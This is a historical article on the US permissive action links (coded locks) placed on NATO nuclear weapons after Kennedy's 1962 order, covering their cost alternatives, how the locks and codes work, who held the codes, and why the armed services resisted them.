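| Alternative | Weapons covered | Installation complete | Total cost | Spending in fiscal year 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert (four aircraft per squadron) | June 1963 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
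| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million | $7.8 million |
| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces, including the British ones | December 1963 | $10.2 million | $8.7 million |
| IV | As III, plus American forces' weapons committed and dispersed to NATO, except those on American delivery systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million | $10.7 million |
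| V | As IV, plus the American weapons based in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million | $10.7 million |

The first alternative covered the weapons that had alarmed the committee most, and it was cheap and quick. Each step beyond it settled one of the policy questions. Treating Britain like every other ally, the step from II to III, added $2.1 million and two months. Putting locks on American forces' weapons, the two steps from III to V, added $13.2 million, or 56 percent of the cost of the full program, and another eight months. Choosing V over IV made no difference to the first year's spending, but the government would have to commit the whole sum at the start.

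Wiesner concluded that the laboratories could equip every nuclear weapon dispersed to the European theater with "reasonably effective" locks at relatively small cost. Except for the Davy Crockett, Kennedy could therefore decide how many weapons to cover "solely in terms of broad policy considerations." But Wiesner admitted that the equipment had shortcomings and that no lock then available could guarantee that a seized weapon would stay useless.

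He also answered two likely objections. On reliability, he said that the equipment was simple and that people now generally agreed it would not make the weapons less dependable. On readiness, he argued that any channel able to carry an order to fire could also carry a combination. If necessary, the authorities could give the combination to the American custodian with the unit, and the weapon would be as ready as it was without a lock. This option made the widest program easier for the military to accept, but it also meant that giving out the combination early would cancel most of the lock's effect.

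### The order and the money

Kennedy chose Alternative V. His order, National Security Action Memorandum 160, went to the Secretaries of State and Defense, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and the director of the budget. It committed the government to obtain locks for all nuclear weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed to NATO commands," whether for American or allied forces.

Kennedy did not give his reasons in the order. The National Security Archive's editors, in notes that OpEdNews reprints, suggest that the first alternative fell out of favor perhaps because it seemed inequitable, which is a reasonable guess. A program for Italy, Turkey and the allied alert squadrons would have shown those governments that Washington distrusted them, and one for allied weapons alone would have shown distrust of the whole alliance. Members of the Joint Committee had called it "questionable"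 to treat all NATO members uniformly, which is what Kennedy now did. Fairness may not have been the only motive, since Wiesner's memorandum also mentioned unauthorized use by American troops. The order left some of the diplomacy for later, since McNamara was to submit an installation schedule after consulting Rusk on the political problems of assigning some weapons to American forces and others to allies.

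Not every nuclear weapon got a lock. Pentagon officials had thought the Davy Crockett could take one, but the locks turned out to be too heavy for it. Kennedy's order did not apply outside NATO, and Wiesner had not mentioned submarine missiles in any of his alternatives.

Kennedy was also more cautious than his adviser about future locks. Wiesner had recommended a vigorous program to develop an electronic lock and build it into all future weapons, so that the option of using one would always exist. Kennedy ordered urgent research into whether more advanced locks were feasible and desirable, without committing the government to install them. He required locks on NATO's weapons but left open whether any others would have them.

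The money for the locks came through a supplementary appropriation to the Atomic Energy Commission. Stevens puts it at $23 million, which matches the cost of Alternative V. Because the commission paid, the locks did not compete for funds with the services' own aircraft and missiles. Smith and Cotter meanwhile gave many briefings in Washington, flying in from Albuquerque with about 25 pounds of lock hardware, controllers and batteries as carry-on luggage. They later went to Europe to help officers devise a system for managing the codes and releasing them on the President's authority. Taylor had asked early in 1962 who should hold the code, and Wiesner had replied only that any level of command could.

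According to Rizzuto, a National Security Council memorandum of March 22, 1963, gave the project, by then called PAL, the highest national priority. Under Wiesner's schedule, the Jupiter missiles and the allied alert aircraft were to have locks within about three months, and the last American weapons in Europe by August 1964.

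## How does a permissive action link work?

A permissive action link keeps the people holding a nuclear weapon from using it until they receive a code. Before designers sealed the pit inside the weapon, the Americans had the same control by withholding a removable capsule of nuclear material. They can keep the code hundreds of miles from the weapon and, when they decide to release it, send it over the same channels as the order to fire.

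A permissive action link interrupts the steps that make a nuclear weapon ready to explode. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of its safety manual, the weapon's prearming circuits will not work without a coded input. If a pilot drops a locked bomb, there should be no nuclear explosion, although the conventional explosive could still go off and scatter plutonium. The right code only allows arming, so "permissive," the word the armed services insisted on, is accurate. The crew must still arm and release the weapon in the usual way, and any sensors for flight conditions must still detect those conditions.

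### From tumblers to switches

The simpler of the two locks in Wiesner's 1962 plan was a mechanical combination lock. His memorandum, which the White House attached to Kennedy's order, explained that the lock would cover the socket for the arming plug on certain bombs. The plugs for these bombs, for Honest John and Nike-Hercules missiles, and for the eight-inch artillery shell would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents.

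The earliest combination locks took three digits. Later ones took four, so that two people could each learn half of the number, an arrangement known as split knowledge. This goes further than the two-person rule, which the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* treats as the most important part of procedural security. The rule requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, each able to detect a wrong or unauthorized act. It works only if the second person notices such an act and objects. With split knowledge, neither person can open the lock without the other's half of the number.

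Wiesner's other lock was an electromechanical switch of the kind Wilkes had invented at Sandia. A declassified sheet catalogued as the Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) lists the versions then in use. The catalogue date is probably too early, since the sheet mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977. The sheet defines the switches as "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls exercised over nuclear weapon employment," evidently meaning an addition to rules and guards.

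| Type | Code | Weapons on the sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Five digits | Demolition charges, older artillery shells, Honest John, Nike-Hercules |
| Category A switch | One code of four digits | Pershing missile |
| Category B switch, for use with a controller in the cockpit | One code of four digits | Several aircraft bombs and the Walleye glide bomb |
| Category D switch | Six codes of six digits, any of which allows arming | Newer aircraft bombs, Lance missile, newer artillery shells |

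Category F, which is not on the sheet, resembles Category D but takes a twelve-digit code. Most published lists leave out Category C, which seems to have taken a six-digit code and may have been only a late model of Category B. Accounts of the other locks also disagree on details. For example, some list Category A with a five-digit code, and some list the combination locks with a four-digit code.

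The cockpit controller in Category B mattered most for aircraft on alert. A squadron that fears an attack wants its bombers in the air quickly, before anyone has decided whether to use the weapons. If the crew can open the lock from the cockpit, they can take off with the bombs locked and receive the code in flight.

Later models of Category B also limited the number of wrong codes that anyone could enter. A longer code makes a lucky guess less likely, but only a limit on tries prevents someone with enough time from trying every number. With a hypothetical limit of ten tries, someone guessing at random would have one chance in 1,000 of opening a lock with a single four-digit code. A Category D lock has a million possible six-digit codes and opens to any of six of them, so the chance would be about one in 17,000.

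### Disabling the weapon

Wiesner thought that a lock could fully protect a stolen weapon only if the weapon destroyed itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock. Scientists at Livermore had begun working on this in 1961 and by 1964 had shown that a weapon could be made to disable itself when anyone interfered with its lock. In Categories D and F, tampering with the lock or entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon until the factory reassembles it.

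The Pentagon now distinguishes between two ways of disabling a weapon. *Command disablement* is started by a person, perhaps a custodian about to lose his position to an enemy. It disables essential parts without violence and leaves the warhead inoperable. *Active protection* automatically damages or destroys critical components when it senses an attempt to reach them. Neither feature is on every weapon.

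By the late 1980s, specialists believed that even a team with a national laboratory's skills and a set of drawings could not set off one of the newer weapons without its code. Official definitions of use control are less absolute. The Pentagon's 1996 manual refers to measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorized use, and the Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) refers to "precluding or delaying" an unauthorized detonation. A delay still helps if it gives troops time to get the weapon back, and the Department of Energy also requires measures to help recover lost or stolen weapons.

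A weapon that can disable itself might do so when its owner needs it, and an enemy who could not use a captured weapon might disable it instead. The department calls this denial of authorized use and requires its staff and contractors to guard against it as well as against unauthorized use. They must also check whether a control added for one purpose weakens safety or another protection, and record how they resolved any conflict. For example, a device that wrecks a weapon to keep it from a thief must not cause a nuclear explosion.

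### Who holds the number

Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the number that unlocked a weapon. The choice of level would matter, for example, for an allied fighter-bomber on alert in 1963 with a locked American bomb under its wing and an American custodian beside it.

If the number stays at the headquarters of the American commander in Europe, a pilot who takes off without orders, or on orders from his own government, cannot arm his bomb. The custodian does not have the number either, so he cannot help the pilot, willingly or at gunpoint. But if an attack destroys the headquarters or cuts its communications before the number goes out, the bomb is useless for the rest of the war. General Partridge had worried about this danger in 1961.

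Suppose instead that a crisis worsens and headquarters sends the combination to the custodian in the field. The lock and its combination stay the same, but unlocking the bomb no longer depends on a distant headquarters. Wiesner thought this would restore the old "state of readiness and control," which is strictly true only if the custodian opens the lock at once. If he keeps the combination to himself until an order arrives, the pilot still cannot arm the bomb alone, which is better than relying on a sentry with a rifle. But the custodian could now open the lock without permission, and so could anyone who forced the combination out of him.

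A code is also harder to take back than an arming plug, because the custodian still knows it. Headquarters can be sure of regaining control only by changing the code, which Category B locks allowed.

Headquarters also had to decide how many weapons should share a code, a choice that Wiesner mentioned only in passing. If every bomb in Europe had the same code, one short message could release them all, but a single leak could also unlock them all. If every bomb had its own, a leak would affect only one, but a commander under attack would have to send hundreds of codes to the right places. Category D offered a compromise by putting several codes in each weapon, so planners could arrange for one code to open a particular group of weapons while the others stayed locked.

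Cotter, who had carried the early hardware around Washington, later described the same dilemma. Holding the codes in too many places could weaken control, but holding them in too few could leave the forces unable to fire after an enemy attack. He wrote that planners gave high priority to surviving an attack, and that the Defense Department's communications security experts devised a scheme that let commanders pass codes flexibly and recover control after a crisis. Published accounts from the 1980s and early 1990s indicate that a fair number of headquarters held the codes, though officers in charge of individual weapons did not.

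### The order and the code

The code that opens the lock is separate from the order to use the weapon. The codes the President carries identify him to the officers who must carry out his order but do not open any lock. Admiral Gerald Miller told a House subcommittee in 1976 that an order to use nuclear weapons came with a coded proof that it was genuine, which officers checked nearly all the way down the chain of command. An officer therefore needs a valid order to be authorized to use a weapon, and if the weapon is locked, he also needs the code to unlock it.

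In NATO the orders took two routes. Under the Department of Defense's 1996 manual, NATO's major commanders told the allied unit that it had authority for its mission, while American commanders told the American custodians that they could transfer and release the weapon. The custodians handed it over only after valid orders had arrived by both routes. They kept custody after the transfer until an order authorizing release came, though the transfer and release orders normally arrived together. The same procedure applied in wartime. For some systems the custodians also removed a critical part and stored it separately until a genuine order arrived, as they had done with arming plugs in the 1950s.

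Some codes serve purposes other than war. Some locks have accepted a training code, which lets a crew practice and get a realistic response without opening the lock. The Department of Energy's 2026 order also refers to a manual on "logistics codes" for weapons with these locks, so the people who handle and maintain the weapons apparently have codes and procedures of their own.

### Locks on aircraft and missiles

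A coded switch system works on the same principle, but its lock is on the launcher or aircraft rather than inside the warhead. The sheet from the late 1970s, however, uses "coded switches" for the locks inside weapons. According to the Department of Defense, crews of land-based missiles and missile submarines now need a code from outside before they can launch, and bomber crews need one to operate a prearming circuit. The 1996 manual lists a Positive Enable System for intercontinental missiles and a Code Enable System for bombs and for cruise missiles on bombers and submarines.

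A lock's location determines what it protects. A lock on a missile silo stops the crew from launching, but it stays behind if somebody removes the warhead. A lock inside the warhead stays with it, so it suited weapons in Europe, where the Americans feared that an ally or an invading army might seize them. For missiles deep inside the United States, the greater worry was that a crew would launch without orders, which a lock on the launcher could prevent.

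Some weapons had both kinds of lock. On the B-1 bomber, locks inside the bombs protected them on the ground. The cockpit had no controls for these locks, apparently to save money, and on alert aircraft they were open before takeoff. After takeoff, the aircraft's own coded switch kept the crew from using the bombs until an authorization code arrived.

### The safety signal

Modern American weapons also need a coded signal for safety rather than authorization. It operates a strong link, a switch that blocks electricity from reaching the firing system during a crash or fire. The signal is a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses, and any other pattern locks the switch in a safe position. Each weapon has two strong links. One responds to a pattern that a person must enter, because safety rules forbid storing it in the weapon. The other responds to a pattern that the weapon's equipment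 sends after sensing the expected flight path.

The Department of Defense compares a strong link to an electrical combination lock, but a strong link guards against accidents rather than unauthorized use. Designers choose the pattern that activates it so that lightning, static or a damaged wire will not reproduce it by chance, and they put the odds of accidental activation by a natural source at far below one in a million. Because the danger is accidental, the pattern does not need to be secret, and the government usually has not classified it. A permissive action link, by contrast, stops protecting against unauthorized use once the wrong person learns its code.

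The safety signal therefore shows that somebody meant to arm the weapon, but not that he was allowed to, since a rogue pilot can also send it deliberately. Conversely, a coded lock is not a substitute for a strong link. During an alert the lock may already be open when the plane catches fire, and even a closed lock may not keep out stray current, because its designers were trying to stop people. Wilkes's switch came out of work on accidents, but preventing accidents and preventing unauthorized use later went to separate equipment. The two still affect each other, and the 1996 manual calls use control and safety "inseparable" because engineers must check that any new control leaves the weapon safe.

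### What a lock cannot do

Wiesner expected the 1962 equipment to give "probably decisive" protection against one deranged individual, a danger that existing measures already partly addressed. He was certain that it would deter unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis or in battle. He declined to judge whether the locks would meet the legal and political requirements for American control, because this was outside his review.

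Permissive action links make it harder for anyone other than the President to start a nuclear war, but no version of the lock can stop an authorized order. Pentagon policy gives the President sole authority to use American nuclear weapons. If he gives a valid order, the codes that open the locks go out with it, even if he is acting on a false warning.

A lock also does not replace guards and reliable people. The Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) treats coded locks as one kind of protection, along with the two-person rule and the screening of everyone who works with nuclear weapons. Commanders may depart from a safety rule in an emergency, but they may not use a weapon without a genuine order, even in wartime. The Air Force also recognizes a "usability paradox", in which an enemy must believe that the weapons can be used quickly, but the weapons must not be so easy to use that one person's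 act or a mechanical fault could set one off. A commander can balance these two needs partly by choosing where to keep the codes, and may change that choice as a crisis develops.

### What remains secret

Outsiders know the purpose of the locks, their main categories and roughly how their codes grew longer, but the details of how the locks work inside a weapon are mostly secret. The Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) divides the sensitive information into two groups. Sigma 14 covers weaknesses that might let someone use an American weapon without authority or prevent its authorized use. Sigma 15 covers the design and function of the control systems. Access to either group requires specific authorization and a need to know the particular information.

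The Department of Energy notes that some design information about use control falls outside Sigma 15, so the secrecy is not total. But the published accounts are not enough to determine how well the newest locks would resist an expert with time and equipment. Confidence in that resistance comes from people who have seen the classified designs and tests, and outsiders cannot check their judgment.

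## Were the locks meant for allies, accidents or American officers?

Much of the argument over the locks' purpose is now public, though their design is still mostly secret. Kennedy gave no reasons in his order of June 1962, but his advisers, the Joint Committee and the generals did. Some worried about a foreign officer seizing an American bomb, others about a soldier losing his mind or an American commander firing too soon. Later writers have also cited accidents.

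### Wiesner's four objectives

Wiesner's memorandum to Kennedy of May 29, 1962, which the White House attached to the order, has the most useful list of purposes. Wiesner described four objectives a lock could have, each posing harder technical problems than the one before, and gave his opinion of how far the first locks could go toward meeting them.

| Objective, from easiest to hardest | What Wiesner expected of the first locks |
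|---|---|
| Protect weapons from an individual "psychotic" | Existing measures already did this in part, and the locks would add "probably decisive" protection |
| Meet the legal and political requirements of American control | He gave no opinion, because the question was outside his review |
| Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle | The locks would "certainly deter" it |
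| Ensure that an organized group or a foreign power could not use weapons it had seized by force | No lock could fully achieve this until weapons could destroy themselves when somebody tried to bypass it |

Seizure was the hardest case partly because Sandia's simple lock would delay a skilled intruder for only two to four hours, by Taylor's estimate in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link*. The lock would probably stop a pilot who took off without orders, because he could not dismantle a bomb hanging under his wing. But mutinous troops who held a storage site overnight, with a technician who knew the warhead, would have had enough time.

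### More warheads for allies

The White House discussed the locks with Congress mainly as a way for the United States to keep control of weapons held by allied forces. On May 1, 1962, five weeks before the order, Bundy and Gilpatric briefed senior members of the Joint Committee. According to an official's record, *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), the main subject was Kennedy's decision to resume sending nuclear weapons to Europe for allied forces. About 500 warheads had gone there before he halted the shipments. The Pentagon now proposed to send another 125 for strike aircraft, 420 for the battlefield and 480 for air defense, and expected to have roughly 1,580 in place by July.

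Kennedy had attached conditions, including top priority for the locks, starting with the Jupiter missiles. Turkish strike aircraft would get no weapons for the time being. Nobody, American or allied, was to load quick reaction alert aircraft with two-stage weapons, the powerful thermonuclear type. But Gilpatric told Holifield that the new warheads would go out before the locks were installed. The plans for locks were enough for Kennedy to end his halt.

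Gilpatric conceded that the United States had put "the cart before the horse" by selling allies aircraft and missiles that needed nuclear warheads and then feeling obliged to supply the warheads. American forces outside the NATO commands already covered about 90 percent of the Soviet targets. He still maintained there was a military need, because the Soviet units facing the allies had nuclear weapons and NATO's commanders wanted to be able to strike Soviet targets with their own forces. Senator Henry Jackson thought the shipments amounted to proliferation and would damage the chances of an agreement with the Soviet Union to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

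John Conway of the committee's staff asked whether the administration would publish its concept of custody for weapons on alert aircraft. Officials replied that they had done so in general terms and that anything more specific would be undesirable, at least until the locks had "made US custody more effective." Their reply is strong evidence that the locks were meant for allied weapons, because the aircraft that embarrassed the administration were the ones with foreign pilots. It also suggests officials hoped the locks would help with the legal and political requirements that Wiesner declined to judge.

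### Holifield and Lemnitzer

On September 18, 1962, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met the committee in closed session. He was about to leave for Paris to become NATO's Supreme Allied Commander, a post that would make him responsible for most of the weapons Kennedy had ordered locked. The transcript, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), shows that Holifield presided and that Senator Bennett, who had also been on the 1960 tour, attended. Kennedy had signed his order three months earlier, but the administration was still asking Congress for the $23.3 million to carry it out.

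Holifield began by saying the members had been worried on their tour because the United States had custody of the weapons on paper, but there was "very little real custody on our part." He saw an unnecessary risk of espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments or many Communists in government posts. Agnew had then suggested an electronic device, with Americans holding the master control, in case somebody seized the weapons or there was a "Colonel's Revolt."

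The laboratories had developed the device quickly and Kennedy had ordered it installed, but, Holifield said, "they went a little bit further than we had anticipated." The committee saw no need for locks on weapons aboard American ships or entirely in American hands, where a lock might get in the way or cause delay. Holifield also thought it premature to put locks on every system before anyone had experience operating them. He wanted the device used selectively, against saboteurs and spies, and "not from the standpoint of the fail safe type of thing." "Fail safe" was the Air Force's name for a procedure under which bombers turned back unless ordered to go on. Holifield probably meant that he was not asking for a general safeguard against Americans starting a war by mistake.

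Lemnitzer agreed with nearly all of this. He accepted that the locks could be useful in some places, and his first concern was misuse by people of other nationalities. He was wary of adding locks too quickly elsewhere, or at all where weapons were strictly in American custody and out of foreigners' reach. "We can be disarmed, in effect," he warned, by a device that somebody had rushed through. He said that in a nuclear war "communications are going to be tenuous," and he did not want American troops to find their weapons useless because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters.

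Holifield recalled a base that had depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach General Norstad in Paris, and asked whether communications had improved. Lemnitzer said that there had been a great effort to improve them and that new systems would be working before the end of the year.

Much of the 75-minute session was about other matters, chiefly the allies' failure to provide enough conventional troops, but Holifield's remarks on France help explain what he meant by a colonel's revolt. He had just read that machine-gun bullets had hit President de Gaulle's car, one of them passing inches from his head. Holifield thought that de Gaulle was holding France together almost by himself, and that if he died, power might pass to sympathizers of the Algerian terrorists or of the Communists in the French parliament. He considered Germany more stable. His fear had a precedent in April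 1961, when French generals in Algeria rebelled against de Gaulle. By some accounts, the government hurriedly set off a nuclear test device in the Sahara to keep it out of their hands.

Kennedy's order went further than the committee that had prompted it wanted, and it did not suit the committee's purpose well. Holifield wanted protection against seizure, which Wiesner thought the first locks could not fully provide. Wiesner was much more confident that they would stop a lone madman or troops acting without orders in a crisis, and for that purpose it made sense to lock American weapons too.

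Holifield may have simplified his own position, since the committee asked in 1961 for locks on every weapon in NATO Europe, according to the Department of Defense history. The committee's notes for the session with Lemnitzer list two purposes for the devices, to improve custody and to improve "command and control," and the second need not concern allies. But the history may describe an earlier, vaguer recommendation in the terms of Kennedy's later order. Holifield had been on the tour, but by September 1962 he was also arguing against part of the program.

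The locks did not settle the legal question for him either. A lock could stop an ally from using a bomb, but the bomb would still be on an allied plane. He told Lemnitzer that the Atomic Energy Act referred to "transfer" and "possession" but never used the word "custody," and he believed that in some cases actual possession had passed to allies. He would rather change the law than let an "illegal fiction" develop. Senator Bennett worried that local pressures would wear down American custody until it existed mostly on paper.

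### Should allies and Americans have the same rules?

The administration called its reason for treating everyone in NATO alike "uniformity" or "parity." This covered two separate demands, both of which the committee disliked: that allies should have the same weapons as Americans doing the same job, and that Americans should accept the same restrictions as allies.

At the May briefing Gilpatric and Bundy argued for equal weapons. Gilpatric said that the United States could not ask the Germans to build twelve divisions and hold a large part of the front without arming them like the other forces there. Bundy feared that NATO might break up into a collection of national nuclear forces unless it kept a single nuclear position. Holifield replied that he could not accept parity when the Europeans had not met their commitments on conventional troops. Bundy conceded that the principle of equal weapons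 was not absolute.

The dispute over equal restrictions concerned the two-stage weapons. Members of the committee had endorsed keeping these weapons off allied alert aircraft, but they objected when the administration took them off American alert aircraft too, on the grounds that a precaution against allies had weakened American forces. Putting locks on American weapons looked to them like the same mistake, which is why Holifield raised the two-stage decision with Lemnitzer. He and other members had written to Kennedy on May 14 to object to uniform restrictions. Kennedy signed the order for uniform locks three weeks later.

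As Holifield understood it, NATO had never promised to treat its members alike, and each was supposed to contribute and receive according to its abilities. He also noted that Congress had required certain atomic agreements to lie before it for a set period so that it could judge each country separately. If the United States gave a submarine to England, he said, it did not have to give one to Italy. Lemnitzer, who had helped draft the treaty, added that if uniformity had been a main criterion, NATO would have had fifteen strategic air forces, one for each member. He attributed the demand for equal treatment to the "me too" side of human nature.

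This was a good answer to anyone who thought that every ally should have every weapon, but a weaker one to Bundy, whose narrower claim was about forces with the same mission. A German and an American squadron might stand on alert in the same country with the same type of bomb. If only the German squadron's bombs had locks, the Germans would know that they were trusted less. Neither Holifield nor Lemnitzer explained how to avoid that.

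It is hard to tell how offended the allies would have been. Americans predicted that locks would insult them, but nobody in these discussions quoted an ally who had objected to one. The Italian government wanted more control over weapons on its territory, which suggests that at least one ally was worried about American use as well as its own. Still, the order's instruction to consult Rusk on the politics of installation shows that the White House took the risk of offending allies seriously.

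The two-stage decision also weakens the case that Kennedy ordered locks on American weapons in NATO because he distrusted American officers. He had already applied one restriction to both American officers and the allies, and he may have done so again to avoid singling out the allies.

### Did Kennedy want to restrain American commanders?

There is good evidence that Kennedy's advisers wanted the locks to restrain American officers too. Wiesner wrote of unauthorized use "by our own or allied military forces." Stern had warned in 1961 that an American officer might mistake an accident for the start of a war and attack on his own initiative. A general who had served under Thomas Power, head of Strategic Air Command and its long-range bombers, later recalled worrying that Power was not stable.

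But Kennedy's order did not cover the weapons under Power's command in the United States, or those in Asia and the Pacific. If he had mainly feared a rogue American general, he would hardly have limited the program to NATO. The installation schedule, which put allied weapons first, also suggests that this was not his main fear. Stern had said that bombers at home already had a similar device, which may explain why the order left out some weapons, though not those in Asia.

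According to the National Security Archive commentary that OpEdNews reprints, General Partridge had been satisfied with the safeguards on American-held weapons. But he wanted locks to reinforce standing orders that applied to commanders generally.

According to the commentary at OpEdNews, the committee's members recommended in their letter to Kennedy that nuclear weapons be moved back from the front line. They feared that commanders there might decide on their own to fire if a stronger conventional force overran them. This was a danger with American units as well as allied ones. Moving a weapon back makes a sudden attack on it less likely and, unlike locking it, doesn't require a code to arrive before it can be fired.

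Wiesner had argued that any channel able to carry an order to fire could also carry the combination. If he was right, a headquarters that could not send the combination could not send the order either, so the lock would mostly hamper units that were going to fire without a fresh order. Some of those units might have had permission. Documents declassified decades later confirm that presidents had given certain commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. Lemnitzer feared that a lock on an American weapon could disarm a commander who was entitled to use it. Someone worried about a commander's judgment could regard that as the lock's main benefit.

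### A poor defense against accidents

Accidents are part of the history of the locks, but they do not explain Kennedy's order very well. Wilkes invented his switch while working on accidents, Iklé had treated accidental and unauthorized detonation together in 1958, and Holifield's letter to Kennedy mentioned both. But Wiesner left accidents off his list of objectives. According to Taylor, the scientists at Livermore were designing their more advanced lock for four kinds of people acting deliberately: an ally who seized a weapon, a psychotic who tried to fire one, a saboteur who wanted to fire or disable one, and a thief.

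A lock can help with some mishaps. On the bomb that Agnew's party found with its safety wire partly out, a closed lock should have kept a hard landing from arming the weapon. It would also protect against a crew member setting the wrong switches. But a lock may not protect against fire or impact, which can set off the conventional explosive directly and can crush or melt the parts that keep electricity away from the detonators, possibly including the lock itself.

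The choice of weapons is another reason to doubt that the locks were meant to prevent accidents. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two thermonuclear bombs aboard. Bombers based in the United States were an obvious place to start preventing nuclear accidents, but Kennedy's order left them out. At most, locks might have kept an officer from starting a war over an accident, which was Stern's worry.

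### How later writers divide the credit

*Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) treats the locks as a technological solution to the general problem of ensuring that nuclear weapons are used only on proper authority, which means preventing accidental use and use by terrorists, allies, or battlefield commanders acting on their own. This fairly describes what people came to expect from use control, but it gives these dangers too equal a weight as motives in 1962, when allies dominated the discussion and accidents had slipped into the background. Holifield's remarks on the locks raised the danger of a saboteur at a European base, but not of terrorists.

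Feaver's later book, *Guarding the Guardians*, is more concerned with Americans. It covers civilian control over the president's own military, including senior officers with authority to use weapons without his permission and junior officers who physically hold them. This framework suits the quarrel between Wiesner and Lemnitzer, which was about how much freedom American commanders should keep. It suits Holifield less well, because he was a civilian and a fierce defender of civilian control, yet on American-held weapons he sided with the general against the President's order.

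Historians of nuclear sharing in NATO start from the allied bases. The National Security Archive headlines its documents with the claim that the United States wanted the locks to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One." The phrases match Taylor's description of Livermore's work, and Taylor complained that the scientists there had set their own objectives, so the phrases are good evidence of the designers' aims but weaker evidence of Kennedy's. In its notes on the order itself, the Archive gives a broader account that includes unauthorized or premature use by American forces.

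The allied explanation best explains how the program began, which weapons came first, and why it did not extend beyond NATO. It cannot by itself explain why Kennedy funded the most expensive of Wiesner's five alternatives, which included locks for American weapons in Britain and on carriers. He had at least two possible reasons for that, fairness to allies and doubts about commanders in a crisis, and he could have acted on both. His rule still applies. Majnemer (2025) estimates that about 100 American bombs remain in five NATO countries, some for allied pilots and some for American ones, and all of them have locks.

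## Why did the armed services resist, and how far were locks installed?

Agnew showed an early version of the lock to the Joint Committee in a closed hearing, and the members thought it essential. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines all opposed it, and so did General Norstad in Europe and General Power at Strategic Air Command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness," and they put readiness first. They considered the nuclear weapons in Europe already "adequately safe, within the limits of the operational requirements imposed on them."

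The Chiefs conceded a good deal with that last phrase, since one operational requirement was quick reaction alert, the practice that had alarmed the committee. But the services also had serious arguments that a lock might hurt them in a war, and some of their fears proved correct.

### What a lock could cost in a war

To open Agnew's early version, two custodians ran a cable from a decoder box to the weapon, and each used the box's knobs to enter the two digits he knew. Small gears inside the weapon then took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to open the switch. An alert crew had fifteen minutes to get into the air, so the slowest opening took a sixth of that time. According to Stevens, crews also had to open the first production type, later called Category A, on the ground. A missile crew therefore needed the code before it could commit its missile to a target, perhaps during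 an attack.

Wiesner had assured Kennedy that such simple equipment would not make the weapons less reliable, but he was talking about the switch in the warhead. The batteries and battery chargers used with it developed reliability problems. A flat battery does not damage the warhead, but the crew cannot unlock and use the weapon until it finds another battery. Sandia sent two engineers, Ken Flynn and Gene Ives, to help the troops with the hardware and procedures and to report what needed redesigning.

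The services worried more that the codes would never arrive, and the government's own analysts found grounds for that fear. Bruce Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer and scholar of nuclear command, describes a set of their once-secret studies, which the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained. All of them concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill American political and military leaders and destroy the means of sending launch orders.

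According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, Eisenhower had already authorized senior commanders in 1957 to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the United States came under nuclear attack and the President was out of reach or unable to respond. A 1959 memorandum from the Joint Chiefs to the head of Strategic Air Command limited this authority to emergencies that clearly left no time for the President or his successor to decide. Lemnitzer feared that a lock would disarm these commanders.

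Locks could also make a surprise attack more tempting. An enemy who knew that a few headquarters held all the codes could hope to disable NATO's nuclear forces by destroying those headquarters, without having to find the weapons. This was another reason to spread the codes among many headquarters.

The strength of the communications argument depended on how well the communications worked, which the Pentagon set out to measure in 1962. Lemnitzer (1962), in *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas*, sent Bundy the scripts of a briefing that the Joint Staff had given him on September 8. McNamara had ordered a study to trace the network from each weapon site up to the headquarters of the American commander in Europe. The commander was also to send simulated release messages down the normal channels, at random and without warning, and report what needed fixing.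 The staff expected results by October 1. The tests were needed with or without locks, because units with unlocked weapons were also supposed to wait for a release message.

### "Prescribed" or "permissive"

Some of the resistance was about trust. The services insisted on changing the name from Prescribed to Permissive Action Link, a change that Stevens calls "subtle but critical" and connects to the quarrel between civilian and military interests. "Prescribed" suggests that someone else dictates what the crew does, while "permissive" suggests that the link exists to let the crew act.

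"Prescribed" is better supported as the original word than "proscribed" (forbidden), which appears in some retellings, because Stevens worked from documents and from conversations with the people involved. Garwin's "preventive" suggests that more than one name was in use. Stern was already saying "permissive" early in 1961, so the services may have picked up the word rather than coined it. Kennedy's order called the devices simply "permissive links."

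At Sandia, Cotter and Smith kept the locks separate from the laboratory's safety work and told few people about them, because of what Stevens calls "extreme sensitivities" with the services. Stevens knew little about the locks in 1961, when he took over coordinating a joint safety report by the three weapons laboratories. He tried to remove a passage in which Marvin Gustavson of Livermore argued hard for his laboratory's much more elaborate lock. Gustavson replied that he had toned it down as far as he was going to, and that Livermore would withdraw its endorsement if the rewording went on. Sandia gave in. The recommendation that survived was only that somebody should investigate ways of making nuclear weapons more tamper-resistant.

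Sandia had already offended people with its environmental sensors, which some of its staff called "goofproofers." Stevens heard that somebody had bluntly told a Sandia manager that the Air Force had no "goof off" personnel. The sensors implied only that a crew might be careless, whereas a lock on an American weapon implied something worse, that American officers might be mad or disobedient. Some officers continued to believe that civilians had forced the locks on them and put their missions at risk, and Stevens writes that the resentment never entirely went away.

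### Moving weapons without releasing them

Officers accepted the locks more readily once they saw that the locks could benefit them. One immediate benefit was that the plans for locks had ended Kennedy's halt on shipments for allied forces.

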